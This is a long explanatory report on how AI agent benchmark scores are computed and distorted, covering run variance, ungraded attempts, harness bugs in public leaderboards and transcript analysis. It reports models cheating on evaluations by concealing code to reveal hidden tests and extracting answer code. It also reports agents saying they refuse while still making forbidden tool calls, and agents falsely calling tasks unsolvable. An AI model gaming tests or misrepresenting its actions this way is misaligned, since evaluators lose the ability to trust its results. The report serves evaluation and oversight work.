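Some reports give the score of a single run without saying whether it was the only run or the best of several. System A scores 60% in every run, so it doesn't matter which one its developer reports. System B's 30 successes could be split across its five runs as 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Its developer could publish only the best run, claim 80%, and appear to beat System A by 20 points.

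The effect is smaller on a large benchmark but still matters. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in the scaffold R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, with single runs from 21.4% to 26.4%. Publishing only the best run would have raised the reported score by 2.5 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues point out that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be just noise.

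Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Hardware rounding and the way a server batches requests still cause small differences, which can grow as an agent works. In two runs on a problem from the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

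When there are only a few tasks, the choice of which run to report can change how models compare. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Its best run matched Claude Opus's best run, so a table of best runs would have shown the two models as equal. The example covers one task with three runs per model, so it can't show how often this happens.

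The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs roughly 16(σ/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the median σ of 1.5 points from the SWE-bench Verified experiments, a 2-point difference needs 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference needs 36. Bjarnason and colleagues concede that this is expensive, especially for universities. Even 36 runs would only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, since repeating them can't reduce the uncertainty about performance on other tasks.

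### Attempts without a verdict

The calculations so far assume that every attempt reached the grader. Liu's audit of the airline leaderboard found some that hadn't, and they counted as zeros. Suppose the same is true of five of System A's 20 failures. An evaluator has three ways to score them:

- Count them as failures: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- Drop them: 30 / 45 = 67%.
- Assume that they would all have passed: 35 / 50 = 70%.

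Dropping ungraded attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the graded ones, which is a poor assumption if agents tend to crash on hard tasks. How evaluators treat an ungraded attempt should depend on why it wasn't graded. If the agent ran out of time, a zero is fair, because the time limit was part of the test. If the harness lost its connection, the attempt provides no evidence about the agent, and the evaluator should repeat it.

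Even "drop them" can mean two things. Software that pools all the remaining attempts gets 67%, while software that averages within each task first can get 60%. It gets 60% if all ten tasks still have at least one graded attempt, because the four failing tasks average zero. If the five ungraded attempts all belong to one task, that task drops out of the average and the score becomes 6 / 9, or 67%.

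Missing verdicts can change pass@5 much more than the average. Five missing verdicts change the average by at most 10 points. But if each of the four failing tasks has at least one ungraded attempt that would have passed, System A's true pass@5 is 100% instead of 60%.

The data show only that System A's average lies between 60% and 70%. The width of that range equals the share of attempts without a verdict, so a reader can work it out from the graded fraction (here 45 / 50, or 90%) and the rule for scoring the rest.

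### Attempts that cheat

An evaluator has the same three options when an agent gets the right answer by cheating. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, published a case in which the choice of option changed the result more than twentyfold.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model submitted intermediate work containing concealed code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

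| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This avoids crediting a model for work it didn't do, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success may overestimate the model, and here it gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that figure is so wide. All three figures also depend on detecting cheating, since an unnoticed cheating attempt counts as a success.

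METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A dashboard that showed only one number could have made the model look either unremarkable or like an enormous leap, depending on which figure it used.

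METR published all three figures and explained the difference. Evaluation software rarely makes that easy.

### What evaluation software does with failures

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating AI systems, including Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness. The repositories came from several categories, and each was still active, produced numbers a paper would cite and calculated its own final score. In April 2026 they selected one version of each and read its code to see how it handled events such as crashes, timeouts and answers that a grader couldn't interpret.

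None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped attempts alongside the headline score. Masters and colleagues also rated how serious the problem was. Their ratings add up to 51 because they rated two parts of one repository separately:

- 11 had a fault that could change the headline score itself.
- 31 lost or converted failures in a way that a reader couldn't see in the published results.
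- 9 recorded failures somewhere, but not beside the score.

OpenAI's simple-evals has an example of the most serious type. When it tests factual knowledge with SimpleQA, it labels any verdict from the grading model that it can't interpret as "not attempted". One of its scores is correct answers divided by the total of correct and incorrect answers, which excludes those questions. A model could answer only the questions it is sure of and look extremely accurate. FastChat, the code behind two well-known rankings, gives an answer a score of −1 if it can't read the grading model's verdict, then removes those answers before averaging. If one model's answers cause more unreadable verdicts than another's, the ranking could change without any visible reason.

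Inspect was one of the nine milder cases. It stops on an error by default, but users often turn this off, and the score then appears without a count of errors by type.

The finding of zero out of 50 is strong evidence about popular software, because anyone can check the lines of code cited for each claim. It isn't an estimate for the whole field, since Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately, not at random. It also covers only what the software reports by default, and a careful evaluator can add the missing counts by hand.

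#### Changing the rule but not the records

The same paper lists 37 cases where two reporting rules give different figures for success, cost or time. The LLaMA scores on MMLU are one example. In another, two programs counted the tokens in a single request as 260,421 and 130,213, because only one included text the provider had already stored. The cases vary in strength as evidence. Only 5 apply two rules to exactly the same output, and the others compare separate runs, different definitions of a metric or settings within one program.

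A further experiment by Masters and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. They re-graded stored results from public archives under different rules, so differences in the models' behavior could not explain any change in the grades.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | beat the median entry, or win gold | 34.2% or 13.3% |
| TAU-bench | compare the final database, or the tool calls | up to 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
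| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | fixed rules, or a model as grader | up to 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | count missing solutions as failures, or leave them out | a gap of 15.6 or 13.3 points between two agents |
| GPQA (science questions) | different ways to extract the answer | 1.0 point |
| HumanEval (short programs) | different grading programs | 0.6 points |

The largest effect is the least surprising, since winning gold is harder than beating the median. It misleads only if a report calls both figures the "pass rate". The SWE-bench Verified result is smaller but closer to the System A example. Both agents used the same version of GPT-4o. One submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for only 4, so excluding tasks without a solution favored the first agent.

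Rules matter least for short answers and most for work with many steps, where an evaluator has more to decide. This pattern comes from six benchmarks whose archives happened to allow re-grading, so the size of the effect may differ on other benchmarks.

Researchers can also use stored records to measure behaviour that the original score left out. A safety benchmark called GAP checks whether an agent refuses harmful requests in its written reply. Masters and colleagues found that the agent made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 attempts whose replies GAP's text check had labelled safe. In 997 of those 1,002, the agent refused in writing while carrying out a forbidden action.

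Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card" with their scores. The card contains the attempt records, the rule behind each score and a "drops manifest", which lists the attempts and fields that the score leaves out. For System A, the manifest would list the five ungraded attempts. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't stop a developer from choosing a flattering metric, but it would let readers see the choice and try a different metric.

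### What scores for single items add

The item-level results that Burnell and colleagues wanted researchers to publish allow a more precise comparison between models. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 2 points and one leads by 5. From the averages alone, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8, which gives a 95% margin of 5.5 points, so the lead could be chance. But models tend to get the same questions wrong, and an analyst with item-level scores can account for this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.0 and a margin of 3.9 points, so the 5-point lead is statistically significant.

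Item scores also make it possible to test the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It borrows two measures from educational testing:

- Difficulty is the average score on an item across all models, as a share of the maximum. Confusingly, a higher value means an easier item.
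- Discrimination is the correlation between the models' scores on an item and their total scores on all the other items. A high value means that strong models tend to get the item right and weak models tend to get it wrong.

Suppose five models score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on the rest of a test. On one question, the two weakest are marked right and the three strongest are marked wrong. The difficulty is 0.4, which looks normal, but the discrimination is about −0.81. Probably the answer key is wrong and the strong models are giving the correct answer. Each model's average score would not show this.

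The OpenEval analysis applied these measures to 567 MMLU items, using 66 models from before November 2023, and to 1,000 items from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, as its designers had intended, but some poor items remained despite expert review. A substantial share of its items had also become so easy that they no longer helped distinguish the newer models from one another.

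These measures flag items that may be flawed, but someone still has to read the question. An item can have low discrimination because it is ambiguous, has the wrong key, or tests a legitimate skill that the rest of the test barely covers. An item that every model gets right can't discriminate at all. Difficulty also depends on which models took the test, so the MMLU and MMLU-Pro values aren't comparable. Within MMLU-Pro, the estimates stayed fairly stable when the analysts used a larger pool of 122 models and left out one developer's models at a time.

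Patterns across many items can show that a test measures the wrong thing. Task 15 of bAbI is supposed to test simple deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The analysts grouped items on which models tended to succeed or fail together. If the test measured only deduction, these groups should have been unrelated to which animal was the answer. But one group consisted of 240 items whose answer was "sheep", and in another, the answer was "wolf" for 326 of 329 items. Part of a model's score apparently reflected which animals it tended to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because people commonly fear wolves, would gain points without any deduction.

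The same method gave a more favourable picture of MMLU-Pro. Differences between models depended more on the type of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or applying a concept to a case, than on the school subject. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5 proposed the group labels, which people then revised, and the paper presents the interpretation as descriptive. But if the interpretation is right, a breakdown by subject could fail to show the differences that matter most.

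### The figures that would expose each loss

A report on Systems A and B could avoid most of the problems in this example by stating how many tasks had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes. From these six counts alone, a reader can calculate the average, the standard error over tasks, and pass@k and pass^k for any k up to 5. Avoiding the other losses would take a few more figures.

| What a single score leaves out | Smallest addition that exposes it | Example |
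|---|---|---|
| Consistency, and uncertainty over tasks | number of tasks with each count of successes | A: 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6; B: 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 |
| Related tasks | number of separate groups, and a standard error that allows for them | DROP: 1.34 points instead of 0.44 |
| Choice of run | number of runs, lowest and highest score | B: 5 runs, 40% to 80% |
| Missing verdicts | attempts planned and graded, and the rule for the rest | A: 50 planned, 45 graded, the rest counted as 0 |
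| Cheating | the result under each treatment | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, about 71 or over 270 hours |
| Meaning of success | the rule, and the score under any common alternative | MLE-Bench: 34.2% above the median, 13.3% gold |
| Faulty items | every model's score on every item | an item that strong models fail and weak models pass |

All of these except the item scores fit in a few lines beneath the headline score. The item scores need their own file, with a row for each model and item.

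## Checking that the figures follow from the records

Anyone with the records behind a published score can recalculate the score and see whether it matches. Liu did this for HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard without running an agent or calling a model. The audit is a single-author preprint, but its scripts are public, and HAL's maintainers have reproduced the three of its four findings that concern HAL on their own archive.

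### The procedure

Re-deriving a figure takes six steps:

1. **Fix the versions.** Find out which versions of the harness, grading code, tasks and reference answers produced the figure, and install them. HAL installed its airline agents from a modified copy of the benchmark, in which the reference solutions to three of the 50 tasks were different. Liu graded the attempts against both sets and got the same overall results.
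2. **Count the attempts.** Compare the number in the records with the number planned, and look for gaps and duplicates.
3. **Separate graded from ungraded attempts.** Look for evidence that the grading code ran. A stored zero isn't evidence, because many harnesses write a zero when nothing happened.
4. **Recompute the score and the cost.** Start from individual actions and model calls, not from totals stored in the same file.
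5. **Compare the results with the published figures.**
6. **Explain every difference.** A match deserves some suspicion too, since repeating a faulty calculation gives the same faulty answer.

The auditor's own method also needs testing, ideally on attempts whose results nobody disputes. Liu reran the grader on 1,951 airline attempts that HAL had graded and got the recorded result every time.

Re-grading an Inspect log can run code named in the log, so UK AISI advises people to re-grade only logs they trust. Viewing a log or recalculating its averages doesn't run that code. An auditor often has no reason to trust the log, and should therefore re-grade it on an isolated machine, with a separately obtained copy of the grading code.

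### Attempts that never reached the grader

HAL ran nine models on the airline tasks in both of two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes data, the Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 percentage points across the nine models. This gap seemed to show that a general-purpose agent does much worse on a specialised job.

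The real cause was how the conversations ended. TAU-bench grades an attempt only if the conversation formally ends, either because the agent calls an ending tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist finishes by sending the customer a closing message and exiting. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, and when it doesn't, the grading code never compares the databases. HAL stored these attempts as zeros.

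Grading ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. The leaderboard couldn't show this because ungraded attempts counted as zeros, just as failed ones did, and the log was misleading because it contained the same zeros. The only clue was in the raw record, where the ungraded attempts had no ending event. They stopped on a message to the customer, typically after nine actions and far below any step limit.

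Liu replayed the agents' own actions in the benchmark's environment and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the gap. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
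| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The scaffolds tie overall, but the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by small margins. Its large leads for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash make up the difference. Each model's Generalist figure comes from only 40 to 82 attempts. With 82 attempts and an accuracy near 0.4, the standard error is at least 5 points, so a 3-point gap like o4-mini's could easily be chance. The evidence for the change in Generalist scores is stronger, because every model's score went up.

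Most of the extra passes come from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. TAU-bench's rule passes such an attempt if the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could also pass. Tool-Calling benefits from the same leniency, so the comparison between scaffolds is fair, but these passes are little evidence of how good either one is. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. These passes are better evidence of skill, because all 23 attempts that newly passed contain the required change among the agent's own tool calls, which means HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

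The corrected figure may even be slightly low. When Liu tested the replay on Generalist attempts that HAL had graded, it matched the recorded result 84% of the time, compared with 97% for Tool-Calling. In nearly every disagreement, HAL's grader had passed an attempt that the replay failed.

### Costs counted twice

HAL's harness logs each model call with a tracing library, which records operations as "spans" that can be nested. In many runs, a wrapper function called the model provider's own software and the library recorded both, so a single paid request appeared as an outer and an inner span with the same response and token counts. HAL's cost calculation added up every span, so it counted these requests twice.

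The reported usage was exactly double the real usage in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. Whether a run was affected depended on the path its requests took, which varied with the scaffold and the provider. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two showed about twice the real cost. Doubling only some of the costs can change how agents rank by cost, whereas doubling all of them would not. For example, if one agent really costs $60 and another $40, doubling only the second makes it look more expensive, at $80.

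HAL listed the cost of running Claude Opus 4.1 with the Tool-Calling scaffold on 50 airline tasks as $149.98, but the run had cost $74.99. The listed figure works out to about $3.00 per task instead of $1.50, and a buyer would find either price believable.

The log can also mislead an auditor here. The archive's own results field contains the doubled cost, and adding up every logged call reproduces HAL's reported usage in 133 of the 134 runs, which an auditor could take as near-perfect confirmation. To find the error, the auditor has to notice that two entries carry the same response and count only the outermost (root) span. HAL's team had removed such duplicates when preparing transcripts for its own analysis, but the code that filled the cost column didn't remove them.

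### Actions the agent never took

The TAU-bench environment keeps a list of every action taken in it. To work out the correct final database, the grader resets the data and runs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the solution's actions to the list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu compared the action lists with the tool calls the models had written and found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. A researcher who read only the action list would conclude that the agent had done everything right. A new model trained on these records would be trained partly on the grader's reference solutions.

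The mistake also interferes with re-grading. On tasks with at least two actions in the reference solution, replaying the stored lists unchanged reproduced the recorded result only 70% of the time. After Liu removed the grader's actions, agreement rose to 92%.

Readers can't see this from the leaderboard, which shows only scores, or from the individual records, where no entry is labelled with who produced it. Deleting the last few actions doesn't reliably remove the grader's actions. These usually come at the end, but when the Generalist transferred a customer to a human colleague, the harness added the agent's closing message after the grader had finished, which left the grader's actions in the middle.

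Liu had this problem too. HAL didn't record whether an attempt had been graded, so the audit used the grader's stray actions as a sign that it had. The version reported in September looked for these actions only at the end of a record, so it missed 73 graded Generalist attempts. Liu posted a correction on 2 November, and this report uses the corrected figures.

### Re-grading old attempts

Benchmarks change their graders to fix mistakes, which leaves old and new scores on different scales. Re-grading the stored attempts is supposed to solve this, and τ²-bench has a command for it, which Liu applied to public files using four versions of the software. The results ranged from harmless to disastrous:

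| Tasks | What changed | What users were told | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | fixes to the grader | scores are not comparable across versions | no passes lost; one model moves from ninth to joint fifth |
| Airline | success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | a list of fixes, with no warning about comparing scores | 77 of 800 results flip; scores move by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | nothing intended | a warning for each failed call, but no error | four scores fall by 59 to 82 points |

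The banking changes were correct and publicly announced, but they still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions. A difference between a re-graded score and an older one may therefore come from the change in grader. This happened with two older airline files, where the new criteria reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The telecom failure came from a mismatched agent name. In telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, and some attempts used a "solo" mode in which the agent works alone and uses those tools itself. The re-grading command detected this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command therefore rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and every action that needed one returned a "not found" message. The command continued despite these mismatches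 because an earlier change had made it tolerate them so that it could still read old files. It graded a telephone account that had never received the agent's changes and printed a normal-looking score. One file's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.17.

The stored attempts remained intact, so checking the log for damage would have found nothing. Another file, recorded under the name the command recognised, kept its original score after re-grading, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop.

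Graders change often enough to make this a routine concern. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists 27 releases of Inspect from 30 August to 31 October 2026. Several of them can change a score or a cost without any change in the model:

- On 2 September, Inspect stopped picking a winner when a panel of grading models had no majority. It now leaves the attempt unscored and out of the average.
- On 16 September, it began to accept multiple-choice answers written with formatting, such as a letter in bold, which it had previously marked wrong.
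- On 25 September, its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of an answer and the target, began to count repeated words. If the target is "New York, New York", the answer "New York" scores 1.0 when repeats don't count and 0.67 when they do.
- On 19 October, UK AISI fixed an error that had undercounted usage when one call to a provider involved several billed requests.

Any of these changes could therefore make an October score differ from an August one. An auditor can check for them in Inspect's logs, which record the software versions, but not in a dashboard that omits the version number.

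### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, the team warned that costs are overstated by different amounts in different rows and that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and advised users to remove the reference actions from the records. As of 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the archives.

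The τ²-bench findings have less support. As of 3 November, its maintainers had not replied to Liu's report or to a separate report that the original TAU-bench code mixes the grader's actions with the agent's. An outside contributor has proposed a fix for the name check, which gives the telecom finding some independent support but does not confirm it. The maintainers have not yet adopted the fix. Liu's re-grading method also reproduced an official banking score of 24.74% exactly, which suggests that the setup was right.

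### Five checks to publish with a score

Liu proposes five additions that would have exposed these errors. None requires changing a task or its success criteria, but each would miss some kinds of error.

| Check | What it would have caught | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the graded fraction next to each score | the Generalist's ungraded attempts | a grader that runs but gives wrong verdicts |
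| Add up costs from root spans, and publish the ratio of all spans to root spans | a ratio of exactly 2 in 70 runs | wrong prices or token counts within a single span |
| Label every action with who took it: agent, simulated customer or grader | reference solutions listed as the agent's work | actions that the harness never recorded |
| Name the version of the grader and tasks, and publish a before-and-after table with every re-grade | the reversed airline order and the telecom collapse | mistakes that both versions share |
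| Put a list of known errors inside the archive | old records that keep circulating without a warning | copies that people downloaded before the list existed |

The fraction of attempts that were graded is the easiest check and perhaps the most useful. A row that read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped most readers from concluding anything about general-purpose agents. But the fraction has to count the attempts on which the grading code ran, not all the attempts that have a number. Inspect counts an attempt as unscored if a grading model's verdict is unreadable, while UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a model's own unreadable answer as wrong. This is a sensible way to separate grading failures from the model's failures, but it wouldn't have helped with the airline tasks if the benchmark's code had simply returned a zero to Inspect for every unfinished conversation, because all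 of them would have counted as scored.

Liu also wants re-grading software to stop when too many replayed actions return something different from what they originally returned. Such a threshold would have stopped the telecom re-grade, in which every call to a customer's tool failed. An outside contributor has proposed adding one to τ²-bench as an option. When old and new scores can't be reconciled, keeping them separate may be the most honest solution. Since version 2.0.0, τ²-bench has shown old and new scores in separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

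The archive should include a machine-readable list of errors that names the affected records and gives the correction for each. HAL's notes are on its website, so someone who receives the files from a colleague may never see the notes.

### Edits to finished logs

Corrections raise a further problem for an auditor, because the person who corrects a log can also change its score. Inspect's command for leaving attempts out of the averages is `exclude`, and a second command, `zero`, gives them the score of an agent that did nothing. UK AISI documents what each leaves behind:

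| Part of the log | After `exclude` | After `zero` |
|---|---|---|
| Current score | "not a number", marked "excluded" | score of an empty attempt, marked "zeroed" |
| Earlier score | kept in the score's history | kept in the score's history |
| Who and why | author; reason if given | author; reason if given |
| Averages | recalculated without the attempt | recalculated with the new score |
| Transcript and errors | unchanged | unchanged |
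| Log file | overwritten | overwritten |

The `zero` command doesn't always record a score of 0. The evaluator first runs the task with an agent that takes no action, and Inspect copies that agent's score into the log. On a benchmark with TAU-bench's rule, the agent could score 1 on a task that only requires looking something up, so an evaluator who used `zero` to penalise cheating on that task could reward it instead.

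The edit history is useful but easy to overlook. UK AISI explains that the header's list of later changes leaves out edits to scores. A program that reads only the header therefore gets the new average without a list of the scores that changed. The marks "excluded" and "zeroed" should appear in the short summaries of each attempt, which have kept such reasons since early September 2026. The full record contains the earlier score and the name of the person who edited it. The name is weak evidence, because Inspect takes it from the user's own settings unless the user types in a different one.

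Re-grading can leave less of a trace than an edit. By default, Inspect saves a re-graded log as a new file and keeps the old scores beside the new ones. But UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an option that replaces the old scores. An auditor who receives only the resulting file can't reconstruct the original average.

An evaluator who edits a log should therefore give an auditor:

- the log as it was before the edit, or at least a checksum that someone else recorded at the time, since the person who controls the file can also rewrite its history;
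- the old and new score for every edited attempt, with the author, date and reason;
- the headline score before and after the edits;
- the log of the empty attempt, for any score changed with `zero`;
- the rule for choosing which attempts to edit, and evidence that it applied to every attempt and every model.

The rule for choosing attempts matters most, because edits that are individually reasonable can add up to a biased score. Suppose a system passes 28 of 50 attempts, or 56%, and a network fault affected ten of the 50, five of which failed. If the evaluator excludes only those five failures, the score rises to 28 out of 45, or 62%. Each exclusion has a truthful explanation, and the edit history is complete. An auditor would discover the problem only by finding the five passing attempts that had the same fault but were still counted.

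### Why open records are not enough

Liu could do the audit only because HAL published its transcripts and the means to decrypt them, and τ²-bench published its files and code. But the errors went unnoticed in these public records until someone decided to look, and rerunning the published code would only have reproduced them. The audit took a few days and no model calls, so computing costs were not the obstacle. It required someone willing to learn how the grading, tracing and storage code fitted together, and leaderboards currently rely on volunteers for that.

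Liu expects that many similar errors remain undiscovered. Liu argues that the causes are common, since every interactive benchmark needs a way to determine when a conversation is over, and many harnesses log requests through several layers of software. This is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. The errors found so far don't change which generation of models is generally stronger. They matter most for finer comparisons, such as which scaffold to use or which agent is cheaper.

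Organisations that publish scores could do some of this work before publication. One practical method is to have a second person write a separate program that calculates the same figures from the raw records. Liu had the HAL figures checked this way. Writing a separate program takes more work than rerunning the original code, but it is much less likely to repeat any mistake in that code.

Recalculating a figure from the records, even perfectly, does not test the benchmark's rule for what counts as a pass. The Generalist's corrected accuracy of 0.43 follows from the records, but it includes attempts that passed because the agent left the database unchanged. In some of these the agent may have looked up the right information and correctly decided that no change was needed, while in others it may have achieved nothing, and telling them apart requires reading what the agent did.

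## Reading the records to learn what a score means

A correctly computed score counts the attempts that satisfied the grader. People who rely on it usually want to know something else, such as whether the agent has a particular skill, would be useful in practice, or is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues treat these as three separate inferences from the score and collect cases in which each one fails.

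A score can overstate or understate an agent's skill. An agent that finds the answers online gets credit for a skill it didn't use, while an agent with missing tools gets too little credit. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce improved performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the scaffold lacked. A score is also a poor guide to usefulness when the grader checks only part of what users need. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench. A useful agent can also be unsafe. In a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy, the agents violated it in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

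### The steps of a log analysis

Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for log analysis, and Kirgis and colleagues describe four principles. The steps and principles are similar enough to combine into one procedure. The two papers share several authors. Researchers from UK AISI, HAL and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped write the seven-step guide. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the guide as drawing on several evaluators' own projects. The papers' agreement on method therefore reflects shared experience and is not independent confirmation.

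The evaluator begins with a question that evidence could answer. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad, but "Did the agent fail because it refused?" suggests signs to look for, such as an apology, a change of subject or a claim that the task is impossible. The question also determines how accurate the labels have to be. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases, so the search can produce many false alarms as long as it misses few real cases. An evaluator who wants to show that a habit makes success more likely needs labels with few errors of either kind.

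The evaluator then checks that the transcripts contain what the question requires, such as the agent's full instructions or the outcome of every attempt. Transcripts can also contain misleading extra material. HAL's airline records include grader actions stored as the agent's, which an evaluator has to remove before using the records. The evaluator also reads the error messages, because they can affect the agent's behavior. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages contained a folder path that revealed to the agent that it was in an evaluation, and researchers noticed this only later.

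A person has to read some transcripts before anyone can write a good rule for labelling them. A random selection gives a fair picture of the whole set, but Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking where problems tend to be:

- attempts that ended at or near a limit;
- tasks that the same agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed;
- successes after suspiciously few steps;
- agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

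The reader's notes become a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. A person, a simple program or a language model can then apply it. The guide's worked example is a search for refusals in attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. Matching words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. The researchers replaced this method with a language model judge, which sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal.

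Judges may start solving the task themselves instead of labelling the transcript, or report content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to tell the judge explicitly that its job is to grade, show it examples of what does and doesn't count, and make it cite the messages behind each label.

To check the judge's labels, people label a set of transcripts themselves, ideally without seeing the judge's answers. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Measuring recall requires checking unflagged transcripts too. The set should also be held out, meaning nobody used it to write or improve the rubric.

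The refusal judge matched a researcher's labels for 99.0% of 400 samples. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of avoidance and ran the judge on the same samples again. The change was sensible, but the second comparison was no longer a held-out test.

The last step relates the labels to outcomes. If cheating appears only in failed attempts, for instance, it hasn't inflated the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a model judge to label 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and reported how often each problem occurred in failed and successful attempts. These are some of the results:

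| Benchmark | Problem | Failed attempts with it | Successful attempts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | at least one tool call failed | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | the environment blocked progress | 40% | 11% |
| AssistantBench (web research) | the environment blocked progress | 56% | 2% |

Nearly every SciCode attempt had tool errors, so they can't explain why some attempts failed and others didn't. On CORE-Bench, barriers such as software that wouldn't install were almost four times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. AssistantBench shows a more striking difference, largely because its rubric flags only attempts that ended without a final answer, and such attempts can hardly succeed.

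Even a real difference doesn't show that removing the problem would turn a failure into a success, because the agent might then hit another obstacle. HAL's researchers say they couldn't afford to test this, which would require restarting the agent from the point of failure with the error fixed. The same caution applies to good habits. On CORE-Bench, agents that recovered from a failed search for a file succeeded in 28.8% of attempts, compared with 9.7% for the others. Recovering may have helped, or some tasks may have made both recovery and success easier.

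### Half of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues applied their approach to TAU-bench Airline, using attempts by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All the models used the same simple scaffold and were scored on pass^5 (success in all five attempts). The researchers first asked whether the benchmark understates what agents can do.

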